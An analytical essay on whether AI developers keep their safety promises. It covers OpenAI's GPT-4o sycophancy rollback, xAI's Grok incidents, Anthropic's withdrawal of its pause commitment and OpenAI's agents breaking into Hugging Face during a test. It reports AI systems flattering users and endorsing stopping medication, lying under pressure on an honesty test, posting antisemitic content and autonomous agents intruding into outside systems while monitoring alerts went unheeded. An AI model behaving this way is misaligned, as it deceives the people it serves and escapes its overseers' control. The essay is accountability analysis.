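By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, far more sycophantic. Users posted examples of ChatGPT praising foolish business plans and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication.

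Anyone with an account could see that the model had become too flattering, so no reporter or former employee had to uncover the problem. Altman admitted it on 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The model did well in standard tests and in trials with a small group of users, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trials had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong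 call".

OpenAI's admission that it had overruled a warning from its testers deserves more credit than its apology. Outsiders already knew that the model flattered people, but they didn't know about the warning. Without that detail, the lapse would have looked like pure incompetence, which is easier to forgive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later supported OpenAI's account in the New York Times, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). They reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected and that OpenAI had given more weight to the usage figures.

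OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when they were hard to measure and the other results looked good. It also promised better tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase in which users could give early feedback.

Outsiders could confirm the withdrawal within a day by using ChatGPT. They could partly confirm the new tests, because OpenAI began publishing results. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on its own test, which used prompts designed to provoke them. These figures imply that the version of GPT-4o that users had been getting since the withdrawal was still fairly sycophantic, so restoring the old version had removed only the worst of the problem.

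The promise to block launches is the hardest part to check. Outsiders normally never hear about it when a company holds back a model because of its personality, so they usually can't tell whether a company is following such a rule or quietly ignoring it. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 is unusual because the public heard about it.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion. OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. The week after restoring access, it also made GPT-5 friendlier, saying that its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. The earlier sycophancy had come from giving users what they rated highly, and OpenAI still had an incentive to do that after the update.

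### xAI's deadline and its fixes for Grok

By the Seoul deadline of February 2025, xAI had published only a draft framework consisting largely of placeholders. It promised the finished version for May but published it in August.

xAI's framework contained a more definite rule than many of its rivals' frameworks. According to Gallagher, xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself.

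A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. The model may have been more honest, or xAI may have adjusted it until it passed, and one score isn't enough to tell which. Outsiders could debate any of this only because xAI had published its scores and set a numerical limit, which is harder to keep to than a vague commitment.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, had a series of more conspicuous failures. xAI had advertised it as a seeker of truth, which is an aspiration more than a commitment, but it made specific promises after the first of these failures.

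| Date | What Grok did | xAI's explanation | xAI's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone changed its instructions without authorisation | Publish the instructions, review changes to them, monitor replies day and night |
| July 2025 | Posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler | A code update had brought back old instructions | Remove the code and rewrite the instructions |
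| July 2025 | Searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions | The model reasoned that it should match its maker's views | Change the instructions |
| January 2026 | Made sexualised images of real people, including children | Musk blamed users' requests and occasional "hacking" | Limit the feature to paying users, then block such edits on X |

Users of X, the social network where Grok posts its replies, exposed all of these faults, usually within hours. xAI generally answered within days, and in July it said it "deeply" apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior".

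The May incident followed a similar one in February 2025, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's co-founders blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. xAI therefore had a clear reason to introduce reviews three months before it promised them.

As one of its fixes, xAI put Grok's system prompt, the standing text that the chatbot receives before each conversation, on a public website that also shows each change. Few companies have given outsiders such a direct view of a fix. In July, readers could see that xAI had recently added a line encouraging Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them, and that xAI deleted the line after the antisemitic posts.

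But xAI then traced the fault mainly to a separate piece of code that had given Grok other instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The published prompt was therefore an incomplete record of what shaped Grok's replies. It also would not have revealed a fault in the model's training, and readers cannot be certain that Grok is using the text on the website.

The July episode is also the best test of the other two promises from May, the review process and the monitoring team. xAI said the faulty code was live for 16 hours. The review either covered only changes to the prompt or failed, and the monitoring team didn't stop the posts quickly.

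Anyone could test xAI's January 2026 fix by asking Grok for an image. Reuters reporters did so with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and reported in February that Grok still produced sexualised versions in most of their first attempts, even after they told it that the people had not consented. The surge of such images in Grok's public posts had subsided, so xAI had fixed the problem more thoroughly in public posts than in private requests.

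### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Who could confirm the repair | When the company acted | Whether the fault recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Former employees | After exposure, though it already knew | No public report of it |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Only OpenAI | It reworded the pledge after exposure | No repair that outsiders could see |
| Google's safety report | Anyone, for the report; few, for the testing | After exposure | Not with the next flagship; disputed for Deep Think |
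| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Anyone, for the withdrawal; only OpenAI, for the launch rule | Within three days, as users complained | Less sycophancy, on OpenAI's own test |
| xAI's framework and Grok | Anyone, for the prompts and images; only xAI, for the reviews | After exposure | Yes, in new forms |

The companies followed through most reliably when outsiders could check whether they had. Google published its report, OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, and former employees received their letters. Only the computing pledge, which outsiders couldn't check, shows no sign of repair. These cases suggest, but don't prove, that the companies kept their word because others could check.

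Cost explains the same pattern almost as well. A letter to former employees or a longer PDF takes a few days of staff time, and a company can restore an old version of a model overnight. A fifth of OpenAI's chips would have been worth a great deal of money, and OpenAI couldn't use any chips it gave to the Superalignment team for products. To separate the two explanations, we would need a case of an expensive repair that anyone could check, and there is none here.

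xAI's record also suggests that a company can carry out a visible repair and still fail again. It did publish Grok's prompts. The next fault came largely from somewhere else, because xAI had fixed the particular route by which the last error got out and not the habit of changing a widely used chatbot with too little testing. Outsiders who want to predict the next lapse should therefore ask how far a repair reaches beyond the incident that prompted it. OpenAI's promise about GPT-4o reached further, to every future launch, which made it more valuable if kept and much harder to check.

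The warmth of an apology was little help in judging whether a developer would keep its word. xAI gave the fullest apology, in July 2025, and had another serious failure within six months. Google never apologised but did what it had promised. Altman's apology for the exit agreements was the most personal of the group and contained the most disputed claim, but OpenAI did then release former employees from their obligations. An outsider could reasonably have doubted Altman's account of the past and still believed OpenAI's promise about the shares.

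The timing column supports few general conclusions, because all five cases were included only after they became public. A company that fixed a fault before anyone noticed would not appear in the table, and neither would one that successfully hid a fault. So the cases can't show how often developers correct themselves unprompted, or what share of corrections fail. OpenAI has an enormous number of users, many former employees and a lot of press attention, so its lapses are more likely to come out than those of a smaller or more secretive developer. Its three appearances in the table therefore don't show that it is the worst offender.

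The same difficulty affects the last column, because outsiders can't distinguish a fault that recurs in secret from one that has gone away. OpenAI's exit clause lasted about five years before any outsider heard of it, because the people who knew had signed a promise not to tell. A little over two years without a new report is reassuring mainly because former employees now know what to look for and a dozen of them have shown they are willing to speak.

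## Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause

Anthropic itself announced its most disputed lapse. On 24 February 2026, the company published a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that dropped its earlier promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind, and it explained why. Outsiders then had to decide whether a company's admission that it won't keep one promise is a reason to trust its next promise more or less.

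### How the promise changed

Anthropic first published the framework in September 2023. It matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic also promised to stop training more powerful models, or hold back their release, if it could build them faster than it could supply the matching safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints an exchange in which an Anthropic researcher cites that line as proof of a clear commitment.

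Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception, which became broader over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the wording. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, of October 2024, required only that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

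That change left the main promise in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its models if it has a clear lead in developing "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, or if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither condition is met if even one careless rival is close behind.

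Under version 2, a careless rival could also have released Anthropic from its promise, but the two versions differ when the facts are unclear. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model before it can protect the model from theft by a foreign government, and nobody knows whether its nearest rival is six months behind or two years. Under version 2, Anthropic had to wait unless it could show that the rival was about to pass the threshold. Under version 3.0, it may go ahead unless it has clear evidence that no rival will pass the threshold soon. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal, writing that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others had none, and now starts from weaker ones and raises them if others do.

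### What Anthropic offered instead

| Promise in version 3.0 | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes for the date; only partly for the contents, which Anthropic can redact |
| Publish a roadmap of safety goals and report progress | Yes for publication; mostly no for the results, which Anthropic grades itself |
| Keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Partly, by trying to get past the filters; no for its defences against theft |
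| Get an external review when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions | Yes once a review appears; no for whether one is due, which Anthropic decides |
| Commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures | No, unless Anthropic publishes the review, which it didn't promise to do |
| Make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard at similar cost | Hardly |
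| Delay its models in the two situations described above | A long delay would be visible; the conditions depend on Anthropic's judgement |
| Never use contracts to stop staff raising safety concerns | Yes, by current and former employees |
| Publish every revision with a list of changes | Yes, by anyone |

Anthropic calls the roadmap's contents "public goals" rather than "hard commitments", although it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. Williams and Freund like the roadmap but say that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

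The promises that anyone can check are mostly about publishing documents, whereas the promise Anthropic withdrew was about what it would build and release. Outsiders can now learn more about the risks of Anthropic's models than before, but they have less assurance about what the company will do if those risks are high.

Anthropic revised the framework four more times by July, and the changes didn't all go in one direction. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no rule required it, which clarifies its attitude but adds no obligation. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of its directors, the power to demand an external review and approve the reviewers, which constrains Anthropic only if the trust uses it.

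In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" a capable team cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers AI that can replace the few experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Because the new version requires greater ability but less harm, it's hard to say which version would apply first.

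Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) promises to disclose every redaction in a public risk report. But it no longer promises to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and instead guarantees access for at least 200 employees. Anthropic had named the wider staff as a check on its redactions, because they could object if the public version left out something important. It said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

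### The case for withdrawing

Anthropic first argues that the danger from AI depends on every leading developer. This is true, so a pause by one company can't make the world safe, but that doesn't show that such a pause would be useless. Mowshowitz worries that a developer could excuse almost anything by pointing to a worse rival. Version 3.0 partly addresses this worry by requiring Anthropic, if it relies heavily on that excuse, to publish a comparison with its rivals and get the approval of its board and the trust.

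The argument also depends on Anthropic's prediction that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Nobody has tested this prediction. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to act. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such frameworks in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, expects the opposite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal defence of the change, argues that in the present political climate a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. Both accounts are plausible. But Anthropic's account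 holds only if Anthropic is safer than whoever would replace it. Any developer can believe that about itself, and if they all do, none of them will ever pause.

A developer that must pause once it declares a model dangerous has a strong reason not to call it dangerous. Anthropic's own record lends this some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the withdrawal, it decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research. According to Anthropic (2026), ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a detailed case that the risks were under control. It did publish a report on the model's sabotage risk, so it wasn't hiding the problem, but the decision was close, and it was much more convenient for Anthropic to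 find that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

This part of the argument is also an admission against Anthropic's interest. If strict thresholds distort a company's judgement, outsiders should put less weight on the reassuring judgements Anthropic made under such thresholds.

The old commitment did work, however, when it was practical to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards although it was unsure whether its models needed them. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the framework with pushing it to develop better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and says it could meet the third level's standard at a reasonable cost. The next levels looked much harder to meet. Staff generally took them to require protection against hackers backed by governments, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without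 something like a pause, possibly for years. Anthropic also cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible".

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these frameworks. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safety, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. In his experience, ambitious but achievable goals drive work best, and impossible ones distort people's priorities. He wishes the original framework hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral promise.

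Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, so they thought the withdrawal did less harm than it seemed to. They thought Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and then used the exception to avoid pausing, or dropped the promise openly and offered something else. They preferred the last option, but still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the most capable models. They also argued that if the real obstacle is that developers won't act together, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

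Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination to slow development at the frontier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators inside the company access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Those evaluators will be able to confirm a good deal once they arrive, but so far this is only a plan.

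### What staff had told people

Much of the anger in February concerned what employees had said about the framework. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, says Anthropic employees told him on "more than a dozen occasions" that the framework bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He also says some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

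Those conversations were private, but one exchange was in writing. When a critic complained that the framework didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Hubinger now says he was describing the conditions at the time, not promising that they would never change. His words can be read that way, since the critic had asked about the conditions. Mowshowitz finds this explanation unconvincing, because anyone reading the exchange would have concluded that Anthropic had bound itself.

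Hubinger had also cited a commitment to set, by the time Anthropic reached the third safety level, the conditions for halting after that level. Anthropic dropped a very similar commitment in version 2.1, in March 2025, and activated the third level's safeguards two months later. It listed the change and gave the technical reason that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. Still, someone who had relied on Hubinger's assurance would have lost part of it almost a year before Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment.

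Drake Thomas, another employee, gives the most useful testimony because he had a reason to defend the company and still conceded a good deal. He thinks critics have taken Hubinger's comment out of context and that version 3.0 is an improvement. But he says that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thinks this "reflected pretty poor judgement", and includes himself in the criticism. He also agrees that the framework played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

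Karnofsky seems to have been consistent. Habryka himself says that Karnofsky had always described the framework as a weaker sort of commitment, and Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the promise. But if the company's own staff disagreed about whether they had made a binding promise, outsiders had little chance of knowing.

Anthropic had faced a similar complaint before. Around 2022, several people concluded from conversations with Anthropic staff that the company wouldn't "push the frontier" of AI capabilities, meaning it would follow competitors rather than race ahead of them. Ruben Bloom says employees told him this to justify working there. Anthropic later released some of the most capable models in the world, and when critics objected, employees disputed that the company had ever made such a promise.

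The evidence for a broken promise is much weaker here than for the pause. Nobody has produced a public text in which Anthropic makes the commitment, and even Habryka calls the evidence largely private and ambiguous to outsiders. Amodei's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 may have encouraged the belief that Anthropic had made this commitment, but it was not a promise. Mowshowitz's more modest charge is harder to dismiss. He says Anthropic must have known people were choosing jobs and deciding whether to support the company because of this belief, and did nothing to correct them. Thomas thinks this impression mattered considerably more for recruitment than the framework did.

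In both disputes, employees gave stronger assurances than the company later accepted as binding. Outsiders should therefore rely on what Anthropic has published and give little weight to what its staff say in conversation about its future conduct, however sincere they are.

### Does candour make the next promise more believable?

Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept its commitment. Habryka says it was right to abandon the old framework, which he considers unworkable, but that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz considers announcing the change more honest than silently breaking the commitment later, and thanks Anthropic for doing so, but still concludes that the company broke promises people had relied on.

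These views are compatible because someone can be honest about their intentions without reliably carrying them out. A person who rings to cancel every dinner is unreliable but honest, while someone who insists they'll come and then doesn't turn up is dishonest as well as unreliable.

The withdrawal is decent evidence of honesty because Anthropic had easier options. It could have kept the promise on paper and gone on deciding that no model crossed the thresholds, or waited to use the exception until it needed it. Either would probably have brought fewer bad headlines in February, and both would have tempted a company that cared only about appearances.

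Anthropic was not completely honest, though. Thomas says that staff could already read early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change a month later. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2 with the promise intact. The discussions didn't mean that Anthropic had decided on the change, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved it only shortly before publication. But for about a year, outsiders went on reading the old promise, with its exception for careless rivals, while some of the people responsible for it were trying to replace it. When the change came, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn", which is hard to reconcile with removing what Karnofsky calls implied unilateral commitments.

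The withdrawal is evidence against Anthropic's reliability. The company had made a promise for the case in which safety required large sacrifices, and gave it up when those sacrifices began to look likely.

A calculation with invented figures shows how these effects combine. Suppose a developer keeps a promise only if the promise is sincere and the intention behind it lasts until the promise falls due. Before the withdrawal, an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that Anthropic means what it says. Afterwards, Anthropic's candour leads the outsider to raise this to 90%.

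| Kind of promise | Chance the intention lasts, before and after the withdrawal | Chance Anthropic keeps the promise, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and due within months | 95%, then 95% | 67%, then 86% |
| Expensive and due in some years | 80%, then 50% | 56%, then 45% |

By this reasoning, Anthropic's candour about the withdrawal should make outsiders more confident that it will keep promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing its next risk report. They should be less confident than before that it would keep a difficult one, such as delaying a model if it had a clear lead, because they have just seen it fail to carry out a difficult intention. Someone who already trusted Anthropic's sincerity completely would gain nothing from the candour and would only lose confidence in the company.

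Anthropic could make its demanding promises more credible by accepting a penalty for breaking them. By contrast, Karnofsky would like some friction when a company revises its framework, but hopes that people won't assume a looser commitment is bad merely because it's looser. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the enforcement mechanism. Karnofsky has a point that a company should be able to fix bad rules without a scandal. But almost nothing besides public anger held Anthropic to its voluntary promise. If the public stops objecting when a company loosens its commitments, the company's next commitment will be closer to one it can break without consequence.

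Mowshowitz and Habryka also object to Anthropic's continued use of the word "committed". They suggest "intending", which seems fair for the roadmap and for the promises that depend on what rivals do. The choice of word matters less for a report due by a set date, because anyone can check whether Anthropic published it.

### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic published its first risk report with version 3.0 and another in August 2026. The August report covered its models as of 15 July, and the framework requires publication within 30 days of that date. If Anthropic met that deadline, the report came out within six months of the first.

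Anthropic has also met roadmap goals early. By 2 April it had launched its planned research projects on security and finished an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards. A harder goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to find ways round its own filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it could do this, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October 2026 as the completion date. It tested an automated system against the results of bounty programmes run between April and September. That is a sensible comparison, although Anthropic did the judging itself. The other two goals are weaker evidence of its resolve, since launching a project is much easier than finishing one.

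Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report before the framework required any external review, and it did not stop METR from disagreeing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold the company said it hadn't.

Anthropic had already reported some of its own failures in October 2024, when it listed several ways it had fallen short of the first framework. One round of tests finished three days late, and others left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of these failures had posed much risk. Anthropic deserves credit for the list, although the research on American factories found that companies often admit small faults more readily than large ones. Anthropic also dealt with the late tests partly by changing the rule,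 extending the permitted interval from three months to six. It said that the shorter deadline encouraged rushed work. That may be right, but Anthropic changed its rules again in 2026, on a much larger scale.

In all of these cases, Anthropic kept promises that were easy or moderately hard to keep, as the invented example would lead us to expect. This can't show what Anthropic will do when keeping a promise would threaten a major release.

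### The threshold it said it had met

Since November, the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's framework has covered a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research, if the trend seems likely to accelerate. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic prepared for selling shares to the public. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it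 had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold.

Those statements are consistent, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall rate of progress. But readers can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

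The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Less than nine months after removing the automatic pause, Anthropic declared a serious threshold met based on a forecast, when it could have waited for proof. It might have been slower to do so if the declaration had obliged it to stop. Another explanation is that a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which gave Anthropic a reason to be frank there that it never had on its policy page.

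The old framework had a similar threshold, and this is close to the situation in which Anthropic had promised to pause. The old promise might not have applied yet, because that threshold concerned what a particular model could do. Under the current framework, Anthropic's plans at this point include ambitious security research, records of all its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports subject to outside review. On 10 November it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

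The outside review will be the easiest of these to check, because anyone will be able to see whether one accompanies Anthropic's next risk report, due by February 2027. But Anthropic could avoid the review under the current wording. One passage makes reports subject to external review once the company meets the threshold. Another requires a full review only when a report covers a model that crosses that threshold, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 doesn't.

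## OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and Hugging Face told the public first. OpenAI therefore could not choose when its most serious lapse became public, as Anthropic could when it dropped its pause commitment. OpenAI has since published explanations, paused some of its training, cancelled a release and made a series of promises about how it will work.

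Outsiders can date nearly all of these steps, but they depend heavily on OpenAI for the details. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, point out that almost everything known about the incident comes from a few documents. OpenAI supplied a report and a conference briefing, Hugging Face wrote a blog post, and METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published an investigation based on data from OpenAI.

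### Disclosure in July

On 16 July Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

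OpenAI admitted the fault a day after discovering it, which is quick. But Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack and might well have traced it to OpenAI, so the quick admission is weaker evidence of candour than it would have been if nobody had noticed the attack.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was tightening controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", investigating with Hugging Face, and helping a software maker fix a flaw in its product. It had also given Hugging Face access to restricted models for defence, and it promised stronger protections in future training and testing. The statement contained no apology and ended by inviting other security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea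 culpa second".

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked OpenAI to share far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, asked for a transcript of what the agents had done, and Redwood's chief scientist posted a list of 13 points to investigate. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report but gave no date, Forlini (2026) reported on 24 July in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*.

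The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published many of the details a month later, but it did not mention the computing power in any of its August posts about its response. Providing the computing power would have cost OpenAI more than publishing the details, and Hugging Face could have confirmed it more easily.

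OpenAI added to its statement on 28 and 29 July. It named its outside advisers, disclosed that its models had also got into a few accounts on other companies' services, and said it would "continue to notify" the owners. It also said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that took part in the attack. Nguyen and colleagues, who pieced together a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures, say the company found a last version of its research models still running on 29 July. OpenAI may have believed what it wrote the day before. If so, its early assurances were sincere but unreliable, because it didn't yet know everything that was running on its own systems.

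### Pauses, a report and a restart

On 7 August OpenAI announced a separate problem. It could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI said it still intended to release Astra.

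OpenAI made its larger announcement on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It now required automated monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. It also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release.

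Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the announced changes as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI told reporters that the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach. A day before the announcement, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times story that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

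On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report and admitted that it had missed warnings. An internal team had seen an agent misbehaving in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents' unauthorised activity, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Nguyen and colleagues add that another alert on 5 July revealed a serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI put partial fixes in place and resumed the tests on 7 July, days before the attack.

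OpenAI described these warnings slightly differently in two documents it released on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter post that accompanied the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead. Only "should have" admits fault, since "could have" means just that a better outcome was possible. OpenAI also wrote in the post that the incident "should never have occurred".

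The post repeated that the largest training run was on hold. OpenAI restarted the run two days later, on 28 August, and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI began selling the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026) and less than four weeks after it first said that it couldn't rule out the highest level of danger.

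### What a pause can prove when the company sets its terms

OpenAI's case for itself is that it slowed its most valuable work and said so publicly. It said the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", moved staff to safety and security, and published its own rating of Astra before any outsider had publicly tested the model. These are real concessions for a company competing closely with others. They are evidence of how OpenAI will behave in future only to the extent that a less careful company would have acted differently.

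An insincere developer would probably have paused too. The agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and no sensible company would keep running its most expensive work on machines that intruders may still control. Some of the two-week pause was therefore ordinary emergency repair.

The length of the pause doesn't help much in judging OpenAI's credibility either. OpenAI described the two-week pause only after it was over, so nobody outside the company could have watched for an early restart. It never said when the hold on the largest run began. If the hold began after OpenAI traced the attack on 20 July, it lasted less than six weeks, and outsiders can be sure of only the last ten days. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost.

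The weakest part was the condition for restarting. On 18 August OpenAI said it would first "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended, but it did not say what evidence or how much. A restart after a week or a year would have met that condition equally well, so outsiders could learn very little from OpenAI keeping its promise. When OpenAI announced the restart, it published several test results for the Astra model it was about to sell. Its only statement about the restarted run, which was for future versions, was that it had put its new safety and security requirements in place.

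With little extra effort, OpenAI could have made the same pause much more informative by making it possible for the company to fail publicly. It could have published, on 18 August, a test that the models had to pass before the run resumed, or given one of its outside investigators a say in the decision to resume.

The decision about Astra is better evidence of OpenAI's credibility than the length of any pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reached the Critical level. By announcing that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI made itself subject to this requirement. Anthropic had argued in February that strict thresholds tempt a company to find that its models fall just below them. OpenAI had the same temptation and, judging by the public evidence, resisted it.

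OpenAI may have had less incentive to understate Astra's rating, though. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, so a Critical rating doesn't commit the company to any particular delay. Such a rating also signals to customers that the model is extremely capable. And outsiders might have exposed an understated rating soon after release, once they began using Astra to find flaws.

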